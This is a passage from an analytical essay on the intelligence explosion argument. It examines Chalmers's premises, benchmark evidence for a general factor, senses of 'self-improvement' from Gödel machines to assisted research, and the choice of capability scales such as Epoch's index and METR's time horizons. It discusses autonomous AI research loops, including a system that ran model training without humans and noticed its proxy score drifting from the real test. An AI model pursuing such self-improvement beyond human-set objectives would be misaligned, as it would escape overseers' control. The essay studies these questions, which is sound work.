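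This version is valid, and it can't use "intelligence" in two senses because the word doesn't appear. When one word covered both capacities, an explosion in the ability to design AI seemed to bring everything else with it automatically. Using two letters instead makes the link between the capacities an explicit premise, "G loosely tracks H." Whether that premise holds is a question of fact rather than meaning, and it could be true for one capacity and false for another. Chalmers finds it more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and calls the extent of such correlations a substantive open question.

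Loose tracking is also a stronger condition than correlation. Suppose systems with a G of 1, 2, 4 and 8 have an H of 50, 67, 80 and 89. The two capacities rise together, but if H is levelling off towards 100, no amount of G will produce an H of 101.

Chalmers makes the bridging premise easier to satisfy in two ways. First, the link between G and H need only hold for some type of system we could build, such as one family of designs. Second, G can track the capacity to create systems with H instead of tracking H itself. For example, a machine that is excellent at design but poor at diplomacy might still be able to build one that is good at diplomacy.

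### Whether abilities rise together in existing AI systems

When Chalmers wrote in 2010, there was little evidence about which abilities go together in machines. Researchers can now look for it in the results of benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, a single number for each model can summarise much of the data. That number is the model's score on a common factor, similar to the "general intelligence" that psychologists extract from people's test scores.

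AI models' rankings on different benchmarks correlate strongly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 15 or 17 benchmarks (it gives both figures) rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. It was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

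Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from similar cases. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half of the variation, and the benchmarks that contributed most to it all had positive weights.

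*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 models with scores on all five main benchmarks, one component captured 90% of the variation, compared with the 40–60% that psychologists usually find in people. These percentages are only roughly comparable because they depend on the number of tests. Even with five unrelated tests, the largest component would capture at least 20%.

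In the largest study, *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed how more than 4,000 openly available models answered individual questions on six benchmarks. They compared six hypotheses about the abilities behind the answers and preferred the one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Larger models reliably scored higher on the general factor.

The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts an analysis by Ilić, who found a single factor, with an analysis by Burnell and colleagues, who found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It suggests that AI may need a different range of tests from the one psychologists developed for people. Even so, most of this evidence favours a strong common factor.

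### Why the abilities rise together

Among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size correlates with reading ability even though it has no effect on reading, because older children have larger feet and have been at school longer. AI models' scores on different tests can correlate for a similar reason. Epoch AI warns that two models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, because the newer one is better at everything.

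Krakauer tried to remove this effect by subtracting the average improvement over time from each benchmark. The common component then fell from 90% to 77% of the variation, so release dates explain only part of that component. Model size could explain more of it, since developers release large and small models in the same year. Hardy and colleagues' results fit this explanation.

Krakauer also argues that the common factor is breaking up as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, and when he added models to the sample one by one, the share stayed above 90%.

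His other evidence for specialisation also needs care. After he removed the common component from the five benchmarks, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, but removing an evenly weighted component from five tests forces them to average about −0.25 anyway. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and difficult science questions were still positively correlated (0.59), while simpler mathematics problems and difficult science questions were negatively correlated (−0.80).

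Hardy and colleagues found signs of a trade-off in a much larger sample. After they separated out the general factor, training models to follow instructions was associated with a large gain on the factor specific to instruction-following (+1.82) and a loss on the factor specific to "soft reasoning" (−1.03), although the loss was less stable across their repeated estimates. Epoch AI's second component, which was only borderline statistically significant, separated models good at acting as agents on a computer from models good at advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models stood out at the agentic end.

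Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, and the abilities rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world.

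The difference matters for Chalmers's bridging premise because, in the deep world, a machine that improved its successors' programming ability would also improve their other abilities, while in the contingent world it might produce superb programmers that were no better at anything else. Chalmers's weaker condition might still be met in the contingent world, since human developers have raised many separate abilities at once, and a machine better at design than they are might do the same. Like them, it would need suitable training data and ways to test each ability, and it would also need a reason to make the effort.

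### The range that the argument needs

Chalmers's premise is about systems whose G is far above the human level, while the benchmark studies cover existing models on human-written tests. Krakauer treats a benchmark as saturated once the leading models score above 90%, since it can then no longer distinguish between them. Scores near the ceiling cannot show whether the underlying abilities are still rising together.

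Published rankings are also least reliable near the top. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the leaderboard by their general factor, only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%, though about 90% stayed in the top 10%. They conclude that noise in the leaderboard scores, as well as ability, affects which models come first. None of the benchmarks that these studies single out directly measures G, the ability to design better models, though several test programming, which is related.

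The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the bridging premise, that many abilities of AI models have improved together as people have made the models larger and better. This is more evidence than Chalmers had in 2010, and it makes a sharp split between abilities less likely in the next few generations of similar models. Extending the premise to AI++ also requires assuming that nothing levels off before then. The example of an H that approaches 100 shows why a high correlation so far does not justify that assumption.

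### Whether any measure would be too human

Because people wrote the tests, a sceptic can also question what the common factor measures. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, describes this factor as a tendency to score well across benchmarks, and argues that the models influence which benchmarks exist. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had raised a broader objection in his commentary on Chalmers, arguing that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what it is supposed to measure.

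Chalmers replies that a measure centred on humans will at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would still be enormously significant. He also says the argument might still succeed with a less human-centred measure, and that Dennett gives no reason to deny any particular premise.

The first reply defends the importance of the conclusion but doesn't support the amplification premise. That premise needs a measure that correlates with the ability to design AI, and a measure could capture what people care about without doing so. Dennett's objection is therefore more serious for someone who insists on a single measure than for someone who uses Chalmers's G and H. With two capacities, H can be as human-centred as we like, and G can be a skill we test by looking at the systems a designer produces.

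The second reply depends on finding a measure of intelligence that is less tied to humans. Legg and Hutter's formula tries to provide one by leaving out human tasks. But a researcher who adopted it would have to redo the argument using that definition of intelligence, including the step from doing well in many simple environments to designing a better AI.

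## Check what “self-improvement” means at each step

Good's argument is about machines that design other machines, but later writers often call the process self-improvement. That word needs the same check as "intelligence", because people apply it to at least four processes:

- Self-rewriting: a program changes its own code and carries on as the changed program.
- Successor design: a system designs a separate, better system and stays as it was.
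- Assisted research: AI tools speed up the human researchers who build AI.
- Organisational improvement: the people and machines in a company together improve its products, some of which they then use in their own work.

The "self" differs from case to case. In self-rewriting, it is a single program. In successor design, the system that designs a successor does not itself improve, so the "self" can only be the line of descent. In the other two cases, it is AI technology in general, or a company. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains in a footnote that it uses "self" in a purely structural sense and that "recursive auto-improvement" would do as well.

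### Better at tasks or better at improving

A chess program might adjust how it evaluates positions after every thousand games it plays against itself. It gets better at chess, but its method of adjusting stays the same. If it also revised that method so that it learned more from the next thousand games, it would be getting better at improving. The same distinction applies to all four processes. A company that uses AI to make a better image generator may not do its research any faster afterwards, whereas a better research assistant could speed up the next project.

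According to the Alignment Forum's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an agent that improves itself makes linear gains, while one that improves its ability to improve gains exponentially more with each step. The second claim is too strong. The chess program might learn 10% more from each batch of games with its new method, but never find a better method. Its ability to improve would then stop growing, and an explosion requires that growth to continue.

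*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) summarises the levels of self-improving software set out in Yampolskiy's (2015) survey. Self-modification changes a program without necessarily making it better, as when a computer virus alters its code to avoid detection. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method, with diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement raises the capacity to improve. If "recursive" means that improvements increase the capacity to make further improvements, only the strong level is recursive. Zhang and colleagues place nearly all current systems built on language models at the weak level.

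Research papers use the term just as loosely. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found "self-improvement" used for models that revise their own drafts, models that train on data they have generated, agents that rewrite their own code and systems that carry out AI research. They separate bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed external test, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, where it also changes the test or the process by which it improves. Nearly all the papers are about the bounded kind. *CARE* (2026), for example, has "recursive self-improvement" in its title but classes its own method as bounded. Software traces a customer-service agent's errors and retrains the agent automatically, but every new version has to pass evaluation and deployment checks before it reaches customers.

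### The strict end: Gödel machines and seed AI

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the strictest form of self-rewriting, a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful. As Schmidhuber (2003) explains in *Gödel Machines*, the program starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. It also has a set of axioms. These describe its hardware, its own initial code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function, which is a formula that scores future success. It then works as follows:

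1. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites of the software, together with attempted proofs about them.
2. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is.
3. Once it has that proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its software as it is, it keeps searching, so the comparison in step 2 already accounts for better rewrites it might find later. The comparison also accounts for how a rewrite would affect all further rewrites. The machine therefore doesn't need one layer of software to improve its problem solving, another to improve that layer, and so on.

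A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, and Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. With limited time and memory, the machine will also miss improvements whose proofs take too long to find.

If a Gödel machine's axioms are correct, each rewrite it makes is an improvement by the standard of its utility function. But it may not make many rewrites, or even one, and it doesn't have to become more intelligent. Schmidhuber describes environments in which the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible. A Gödel machine there might delete most of its software, including its proof searcher. That would be a provably optimal self-improvement, even though the machine could never improve itself again.

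Seed AI, a term coined by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, drops the requirement of proof. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as an artificial general intelligence that improves itself by recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention. It would probably start with minimal intelligence and reach the human level or beyond after many rounds. Calling a real system a seed AI therefore presupposes that it works without human help and that its rewrites make it better, both of which are disputed elsewhere.

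Today's leading systems also fit the definition poorly, so an argument about seed AI can't simply be applied to them. Most of what a language model can do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, rather than on source code that a programmer could read and edit. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Gödel Agent, which rewrites the code that organises its work but not the language model that this code calls. According to the Alignment Forum entry, self-improvement would probably be harder for neural networks, such as language models, than for a purpose-built seed AI.

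### The broad end: Ord's definition

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for almost any case in which AI helps to make better AI. The term covers cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where AI does all of it. It applies whether a system improves its own files or builds an entirely new system. It also applies whether the system's successors become explosively more intelligent, progress merely speeds up by some multiple, or the gains "quickly fizzle out".

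By this definition, recursive self-improvement has been happening for several years. Ord's examples of partial automation include a 2016 project that used AI to find better methods for training neural networks, and a 2022 project that used AI to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the main calculation in those networks. Because the definition is easy to satisfy, such examples show that AI has contributed to AI development, but not how much or whether the contribution will grow.

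Ord doesn't equivocate, because he treats an explosion as a further possibility that arises only under certain conditions, which most of his paper examines mathematically. *From AGI to ASI* uses a slightly stricter definition, in which improved systems must help research more than their predecessors did. It also keeps autonomy separate, and says an explosive transition is a possibility, particularly if systems can improve themselves fully autonomously across an extended range of capabilities.

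### From assisted research to an explosion

The shift happens when a writer supports a claim with the broad meaning and then draws a conclusion that needs a strict one:

1. AI self-improvement has begun.
2. AI self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion.
3. So a process that leads to an intelligence explosion has begun.

Let self-improvement₁ be any contribution by AI to the development of better AI. Let self-improvement₂ be a process in which AI systems make one improvement after another with little human direction, and each improvement increases the capacity to make the next.

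| Sense in each premise | "Has begun" | "Leads to an explosion" | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement₁ in both | True | Unsupported, since gains may fizzle out | Yes |
| Self-improvement₂ in both | Not shown | Plausible if the gains stay large enough | Yes |
| Self-improvement₁, then self-improvement₂ | True | Plausible if the gains stay large enough | No |

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list three claims that writers tend to conflate: that AI can assist research, that better AI can strengthen this assistance, and that the research can become autonomous enough to sustain itself. Evidence for the first doesn't establish the other two. One of their examples is AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests score them. Its discoveries have improved Google's AI infrastructure, including the scheduling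 of work in data centres, but people supplied its objectives, tests and computers.

To repair the argument, a defender needs a bridging premise that assisted research will turn into autonomous and sustained improvement. That premise partly assumes that faster work on some tasks speeds up the whole process, which may not be true. Suppose a laboratory takes ten months to produce a new model, four for writing code and six for training and experiments. An assistant that doubles the speed of coding reduces the total to eight months. An assistant that wrote the code instantly would reduce it to six, and better coding assistants could not reduce it further.

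The rest of the premise concerns autonomy, which is separate from whether the gains last. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy (who selects and carries out the revisions) from effectiveness (what the revisions achieve), and says they require different evidence. The most autonomous published case that Chen and colleagues found is A-Evolve-Training, which ran the later stages of a language model's training over four rounds and several weeks with no human in the loop. It proposed changes to the data and methods, launched the training runs, read the results and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth of roughly 4,000.

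A-Evolve-Training also appeared to get better at improving. Partway through, it detected that the score it used to choose between candidates had stopped tracking performance on the external test, and it changed its search accordingly. But people had set its objective and the range of changes it could try, and four rounds are too few to show that gains keep coming. The process would be recursive in the strong sense only if the trained models also made later rounds of training more productive.

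### Whether self-improvement has been observed

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), El Louadi argues that no AI design "has ever demonstrated sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement". He reports that experiments produced modest gains over one or two cycles and then levelled off, and that human researchers made every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, write that fragments of the self-improvement loop "are now engineering practice".

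Chalmers's method of barring the disputed word, here "self-improvement", shows how much of this disagreement is verbal. Chen and colleagues say that AI systems have helped improve the algorithms and infrastructure used to build AI, and nothing in El Louadi's denial conflicts with that. El Louadi says that no system has kept improving itself without human direction and without a fixed external test, and Chen and colleagues report no such case. Even A-Evolve-Training, which they describe in their 2026 survey, fits his observation that people define the goal and the search space.

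A factual disagreement remains about whether to expect an intelligence explosion. Good's argument starts with an ultraintelligent machine, and nobody had built one by 2025, so the absence of an explosion is what his argument would lead us to expect. El Louadi thinks that sixty years without an explosion should make us more sceptical, but this counts only against people who predicted that much weaker systems would set one off.

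El Louadi also argues that returns on research are diminishing. By his figures, annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as the leading models approached that limit. The spending figures are better evidence against self-improvement₂ in those years, because they show that progress still depended on people supplying more and more resources. They leave open how much AI assistance was already contributing.

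### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The team found participants through published papers, conference workshops and personal contacts, and asked some of them to suggest others. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed 14 core questions, with room for follow-ups. One author identified the themes in the transcripts, and an AI model, Claude, sorted participants' positions into categories for the charts.

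Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which systems become very good at coding, then take on parts of research, and finally run whole research cycles. Participants also raised technical doubts about explosive growth in sixteen transcripts and mentioned limited computing power in eleven. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from choosing what to research, and often expected the choosing to be harder to automate.

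Participants divided largely by employer on how clear the path is. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought steady improvements would be enough, while academics more often expected to need conceptual breakthroughs. Company researchers said they had watched progress firsthand and seen earlier objections fail. Sceptics replied that companies answer to investors and have reasons to exaggerate, and some participants noted that researchers who believe the path is clear tend to leave academia for the companies.

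The wording of the questions limits what these numbers show. Field and colleagues defined automated AI research broadly, as the work of systems "able to meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. An earlier definition required systems that could replace any remote research worker. The 20 participants who saw a severe risk were therefore not all predicting self-improvement₂. There are also two definitions of an intelligence explosion, one as "exponential growth" in capabilities and a stronger one as explosive growth "beyond our comprehension". The number of outright sceptics varies too. In one place all but one participant accept that autonomous improvement is possible, and in another two dismiss recursive self-improvement.

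The sample wasn't random, and fewer than one in seven of those invited took part, so we can't generalize the proportions to all AI researchers. The interviews are better evidence of the reasons people gave, which date from 2025.

Participants were also split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One problem was what a ban on self-improvement would cover. A participant pointed out that even a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, does some optimising. A ban on self-improvement₁ would prohibit much ordinary programming with AI tools, while a ban on self-improvement₂ might not apply to anything until very late.

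### Whether compounding requires self-reference

Improvement loops in current language models tend to stall. For example, when a model criticises and revises its own answers, the gains level off after a few rounds. Zhang and colleagues propose that such systems lack introspection, which they define as the ability to simulate their own operation, evaluate the result and modify themselves accordingly. They suggest that improvements can compound only when this ability exceeds some threshold.

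They base the idea on work by the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself. He thought that machines below a critical size could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines as complex as themselves or more complex. His design has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a tape that describes all three. The copier duplicates the tape, the constructor builds a new machine from one copy, and the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine, which can then do the same.

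The software counterpart relies on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. For any computable rule f that turns programs into programs, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. Let f turn any program x into a program that simulates x for a limited number of steps, scores the result and outputs a revised version of x. Then some program e does this to its own code. Running each revised program in turn can produce a series of revisions.

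This proves that a self-revising program exists, but not that its revisions improve it. With a poor scoring rule, each version could be worse than the last. Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that a program of this kind can reach any other program in a finite number of revisions. They offer another that a finite, self-contained program able to direct changes to every part of itself must contain a description of its whole body. They call the threshold itself a conjecture. They claim only that introspection is necessary within their formal model, and accept that it wouldn't guarantee rising performance.

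Zhang and colleagues argue that today's language models fall short of the threshold, but they review other people's experiments rather than test for it themselves. For instance, models can partly judge which questions they will answer correctly, but studies conflict on whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Zhang and colleagues call this "quasi-introspection" and conclude that the evidence doesn't show that any current model has crossed the threshold.

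The analogy with von Neumann's machine gives the conjecture limited support. Living things carry a description of themselves in their DNA, and evolution produced more complex organisms from simple ones even though bacteria don't simulate their own operation. That suggests that growth in complexity requires self-description rather than introspection. The stalling also has a competing explanation. Chen and colleagues find that self-training works where a computer can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics, and gets worse where it can't. If so, the stalled systems may lack a reliable test of their work rather than a model of themselves.

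Even if the conjecture is right, it applies only to self-contained programs that rewrite themselves. Engineers have improved AI systems for decades without a full description of their own brains, and an AI system that designed a separate successor wouldn't need a full description of itself either. A critic who used the threshold to rule out an explosion through successor design would be shifting the meaning of "self-improvement", just like the enthusiast who starts from assisted research.

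## Check the scale on which one system is “more intelligent” than another

Even if each machine in a series designs a more intelligent successor, the series could still fall short of superintelligence, because reaching it depends on how much more intelligent each successor is. Measuring that difference requires a scale, and the scale can change from one step of an argument to the next, just as the meaning of a word can.

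### What the proportionality thesis requires

Chalmers stated the proportionality thesis most exactly in 2012: among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ (delta) in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. His case for the amplification premise then runs as follows:

1. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them.
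2. AI₀ had the capacity to create AI₁. Since AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ, the thesis implies that it can create a system, AI₂, that is at least δ more intelligent than AI₁.
3. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and every later machine, so absent defeaters each will create a successor at least δ above itself.
4. Enough gains of at least δ add up to AI++.

If AI₀ scores 100 and AI₁ scores 110, then δ is 10 and the later machines score at least 120, 130, 140 and so on. Chalmers allows a defender to restrict the thesis to one class of systems, one value of δ and a limited number of generations, such as 100, as long as that many gains are enough to reach superintelligence.

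Because δ is a gap, the proportionality thesis presupposes a scale with meaningful intervals, not just a ranking of machines from least to most intelligent. A ranking is like the finishing places in a race, which show that the second runner beat the third but not whether the gap was one second or ten minutes. Finishing times show the size of the gap as well.

Percentages also require a scale with a meaningful zero. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as one at 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Chalmers moves between the two kinds of scale. He introduces δ as a difference, then suggests treating it as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. He also describes diminishing returns in percentages, with a 10% increase leading to a 5% increase, then 2.5%, and so on.

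The choice of scale affects whether returns count as diminishing. If each machine scores 10 points more than the last, starting from 100, the gains are 10%, then 9.1%, then 8.3%. The percentages shrink, but the scores grow without limit. If the gains instead start at 10% and halve each time, as in Chalmers's example, the scores never rise more than about 21% above the starting point. "Returns will diminish" could describe either series, but only the second rules out an explosion.

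The definition of AI++ also relies on intervals, because an AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Suppose a mouse scores 1, the person 100 and a machine 180. The machine's lead over the person is 80 and the person's lead over the mouse is 99, so the machine isn't an AI++. Squaring all three scores keeps them in the same order, but the machine's lead becomes 22,400 and the person's becomes 9,999, so the same machine is now an AI++.

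### Gains that shrink towards a limit

Drew McDermott objected in his commentary that a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition. Each machine in the series must be at least δ more intelligent than the last, which rules out a series with exponentially shrinking gains.

That is a good defence of the argument's validity, but a stipulation can't make real machines improve by δ every time, so the objection now applies to the premise that they will. Chalmers accepts that a critic can question this premise, and he calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to a singularity. He gives three reasons for hope. More intelligent systems will keep finding new methods of design. They can also search by "hill-leaping", which means going straight to a promising but distant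 kind of design instead of making small changes to the current one. And if intelligence does level off, a large increase in speed could still produce some of the effects of an explosion.

None of these reasons shows that gains will stay above a fixed size. In 2012, Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his arguments might largely depend on it.

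There is another problem with δ. Suppose four machines, each of which designed the next, score 100, 110, 115 and 117.5. The gains halve each time and the scores approach 120, as in McDermott's objection. A second researcher reports the same results as 1/(120 − score).

| Machine | Score | Gain | 1/(120 − score) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | | 0.05 | |
| B | 110 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| C | 115 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
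| D | 117.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

On the first scale δ is 10, and machine C's gain is already smaller than that. On the second scale δ is 0.05, every gain is at least that large, and the scores double with each generation. If the pattern continues, the machine seven generations after A will score 6.4 on the second scale, which is 128 times A's score and enough to count as superintelligence if that is defined as 100 times the starting level. On the first scale the same machine will score about 119.84, less than 20 points above A.

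The two researchers agree on the order of the machines and on every test result. So whether every gain reaches δ has no definite answer until something outside the argument settles which scale to use.

Chalmers acknowledged that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore considered only measures that fit well enough with our intuitive ones. But we are better at ranking intelligence by intuition than at judging the size of the gaps. Most people would rank a mouse below a dog and a dog below a person, but few could say which gap is larger, and nobody has experience of gaps above the human level.

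The objections to the singularity about measurement and diminishing returns are closely connected. For example, the four machines' returns diminish on one scale and grow on the other. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the two objections separately in its summary of arguments that the computer scientist Toby Walsh made in 2016.

### Choosing a scale on independent grounds

A scale can have independent support if its numbers predict something we can check. Suppose the four machines took several exams of 120 questions each, and each machine's score is its average number of correct answers. Machine A averaged 20 mistakes per exam and machine D averaged 2.5. A made one mistake in every 6 questions, B one in 12, C one in 24 and D one in 48.

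If the machines will answer separate questions from customers, the first scale is the natural choice. D gets 98% of them right and A gets 83%, so D is better, but not dramatically. If the machines will carry out long calculations in which a single slip ruins the result, the number of questions per mistake matters more, and the second scale tracks that number exactly. D can manage calculations about eight times as long as A can.

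For the proportionality thesis, the relevant task is designing AI systems. A researcher would have to measure how good each machine's designs are, on a scale chosen for reasons independent of the thesis. If the researcher instead defined one unit of intelligence as the gain from one generation to the next, every machine would be exactly one unit ahead of its maker, but a gain of a hundred units might be only a small improvement at designing AI systems.

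Chalmers's restatement using two capacities, G and H, does not avoid the problem. He counts a number as a measure of a capacity if it ranks systems in the right order, though he adds that one might also require degrees of the number to correspond to degrees of the capacity. Without that extra requirement, the four machines have a self-amplifying capacity on the second scale, since doubling a designer's score doubles the score of the best system it can design. The restatement still offers some protection, because rescaling G cannot raise an H that levels off, such as the number of correct answers. A defender of the argument then needs a well-founded scale for H, the capacity we care about.

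### The Epoch index and METR's time horizons

Two common measures of AI progress show how much the choice of scale can matter. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks. Epoch AI gives every model a capability score C and every benchmark a difficulty D, and looks for the values that best fit the results. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

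where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is one half when C equals D, and it rises along an S-shaped curve towards 1. This fixes the models' relative positions. Epoch AI then sets the zero and the size of a point by giving two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, scores of 130 and 150.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often the model succeeds at each. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

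The two measures give very different impressions of the same two models. The index scores below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the time horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

| Measure | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index | 125.8 | 150 | 24.2 points |
| METR 50% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 61 times as long |
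| The same horizon, in doublings from one minute | 1.8 | 7.7 | 5.9 doublings |

METR later corrected its method, and the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Even if GPT-5's horizon were cut by the full 20%, it would be about 49 times as long as GPT-4's.

Much of the contrast comes from how the two organisations report their results. Both fit S-shaped curves. Epoch AI publishes a model's position along the axis of the curve, while METR converts that position from a logarithm back into minutes. If METR published the number of doublings instead, as in the last row, its trend would also be roughly a straight line. Epoch AI could also publish a score that doubled with every 5 index points. A steady rise of 15 points a year would then become an eightfold rise each year, with a doubling every four months.

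That would be close to the pace people usually quote for METR's measure. METR's January table gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time. In September 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 on the index, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

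Mixing the scales can lead to an absurd conclusion. For example, someone might argue that AI capability doubles every four months and GPT-6 Astra has a capability of 167, so the best model four months later should have a capability of 334. The doubling is on METR's scale, while the 167 is on Epoch AI's index. At 14 points a year, that index would take about twelve years to reach 334.

METR's scale has a clear advantage over the index because an hour means something outside the test. The index has an arbitrary zero, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 19% more capable than GPT-4. But using a unit of time doesn't settle how much ability has grown. If a long task is a chain of short steps and any mistake ruins the whole task, halving a model's mistake rate roughly doubles its horizon. As with the exam, we could describe the same progress as exponential growth in task length or as a mistake rate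 approaching zero.

Both scales also become unreliable at the top. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, so the chart can no longer show whether the doubling has continued. As the index's benchmarks become saturated, a leading model's position depends on the few hardest ones. Index scores also change slightly between editions, with OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in one and 142.7 in a later one.

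Neither scale directly measures the ability to design better AI systems, so a steady rise on the index doesn't refute the proportionality thesis, and a doubling horizon doesn't confirm it. People also supplied far more computing power and research effort over these years, whereas the thesis is about what a more capable designer achieves.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

The growth assumption is central to Thorstad's case. His three-part statement of the singularity hypothesis requires general intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until it produces a discontinuity in human history, after which our future depends largely on machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than we are. He cites Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set the minimum at two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. Two orders of magnitude means a hundred times more intelligent, which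 makes sense only on a scale with a meaningful zero. Thorstad therefore grants a good deal when he accepts the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument.

The word "sustained" matters because fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A defender of the singularity argument therefore has to show that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude, and recent growth rates alone can't establish that.

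Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. The most general is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before we look at the evidence for it. Showing that an explosion is physically possible, or that a few considerations point towards one, would not be enough.

His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers in a new field make the easy discoveries first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty drugs approved by the US regulator in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research productivity of the semiconductor industry fell by a factor of eighteen, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending far more on research. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't remove the difficulty, because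 the problems themselves are hard.

The semiconductor figures can also support the case for an intelligence explosion. Research effort rose eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. If the chips had been doing the research, and had become better at it in proportion to their transistors, research capacity would have grown far more than the difficulty did. Falling productivity slows an explosion only if the researchers don't improve fast enough to make up for it. Thorstad can answer this because he denies that intelligence keeps pace with transistors, but then his argument that ideas become harder to find depends on that denial.

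His third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Improving hardware involves slower steps, such as mining materials and building factories, and nobody can expect all of them to become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

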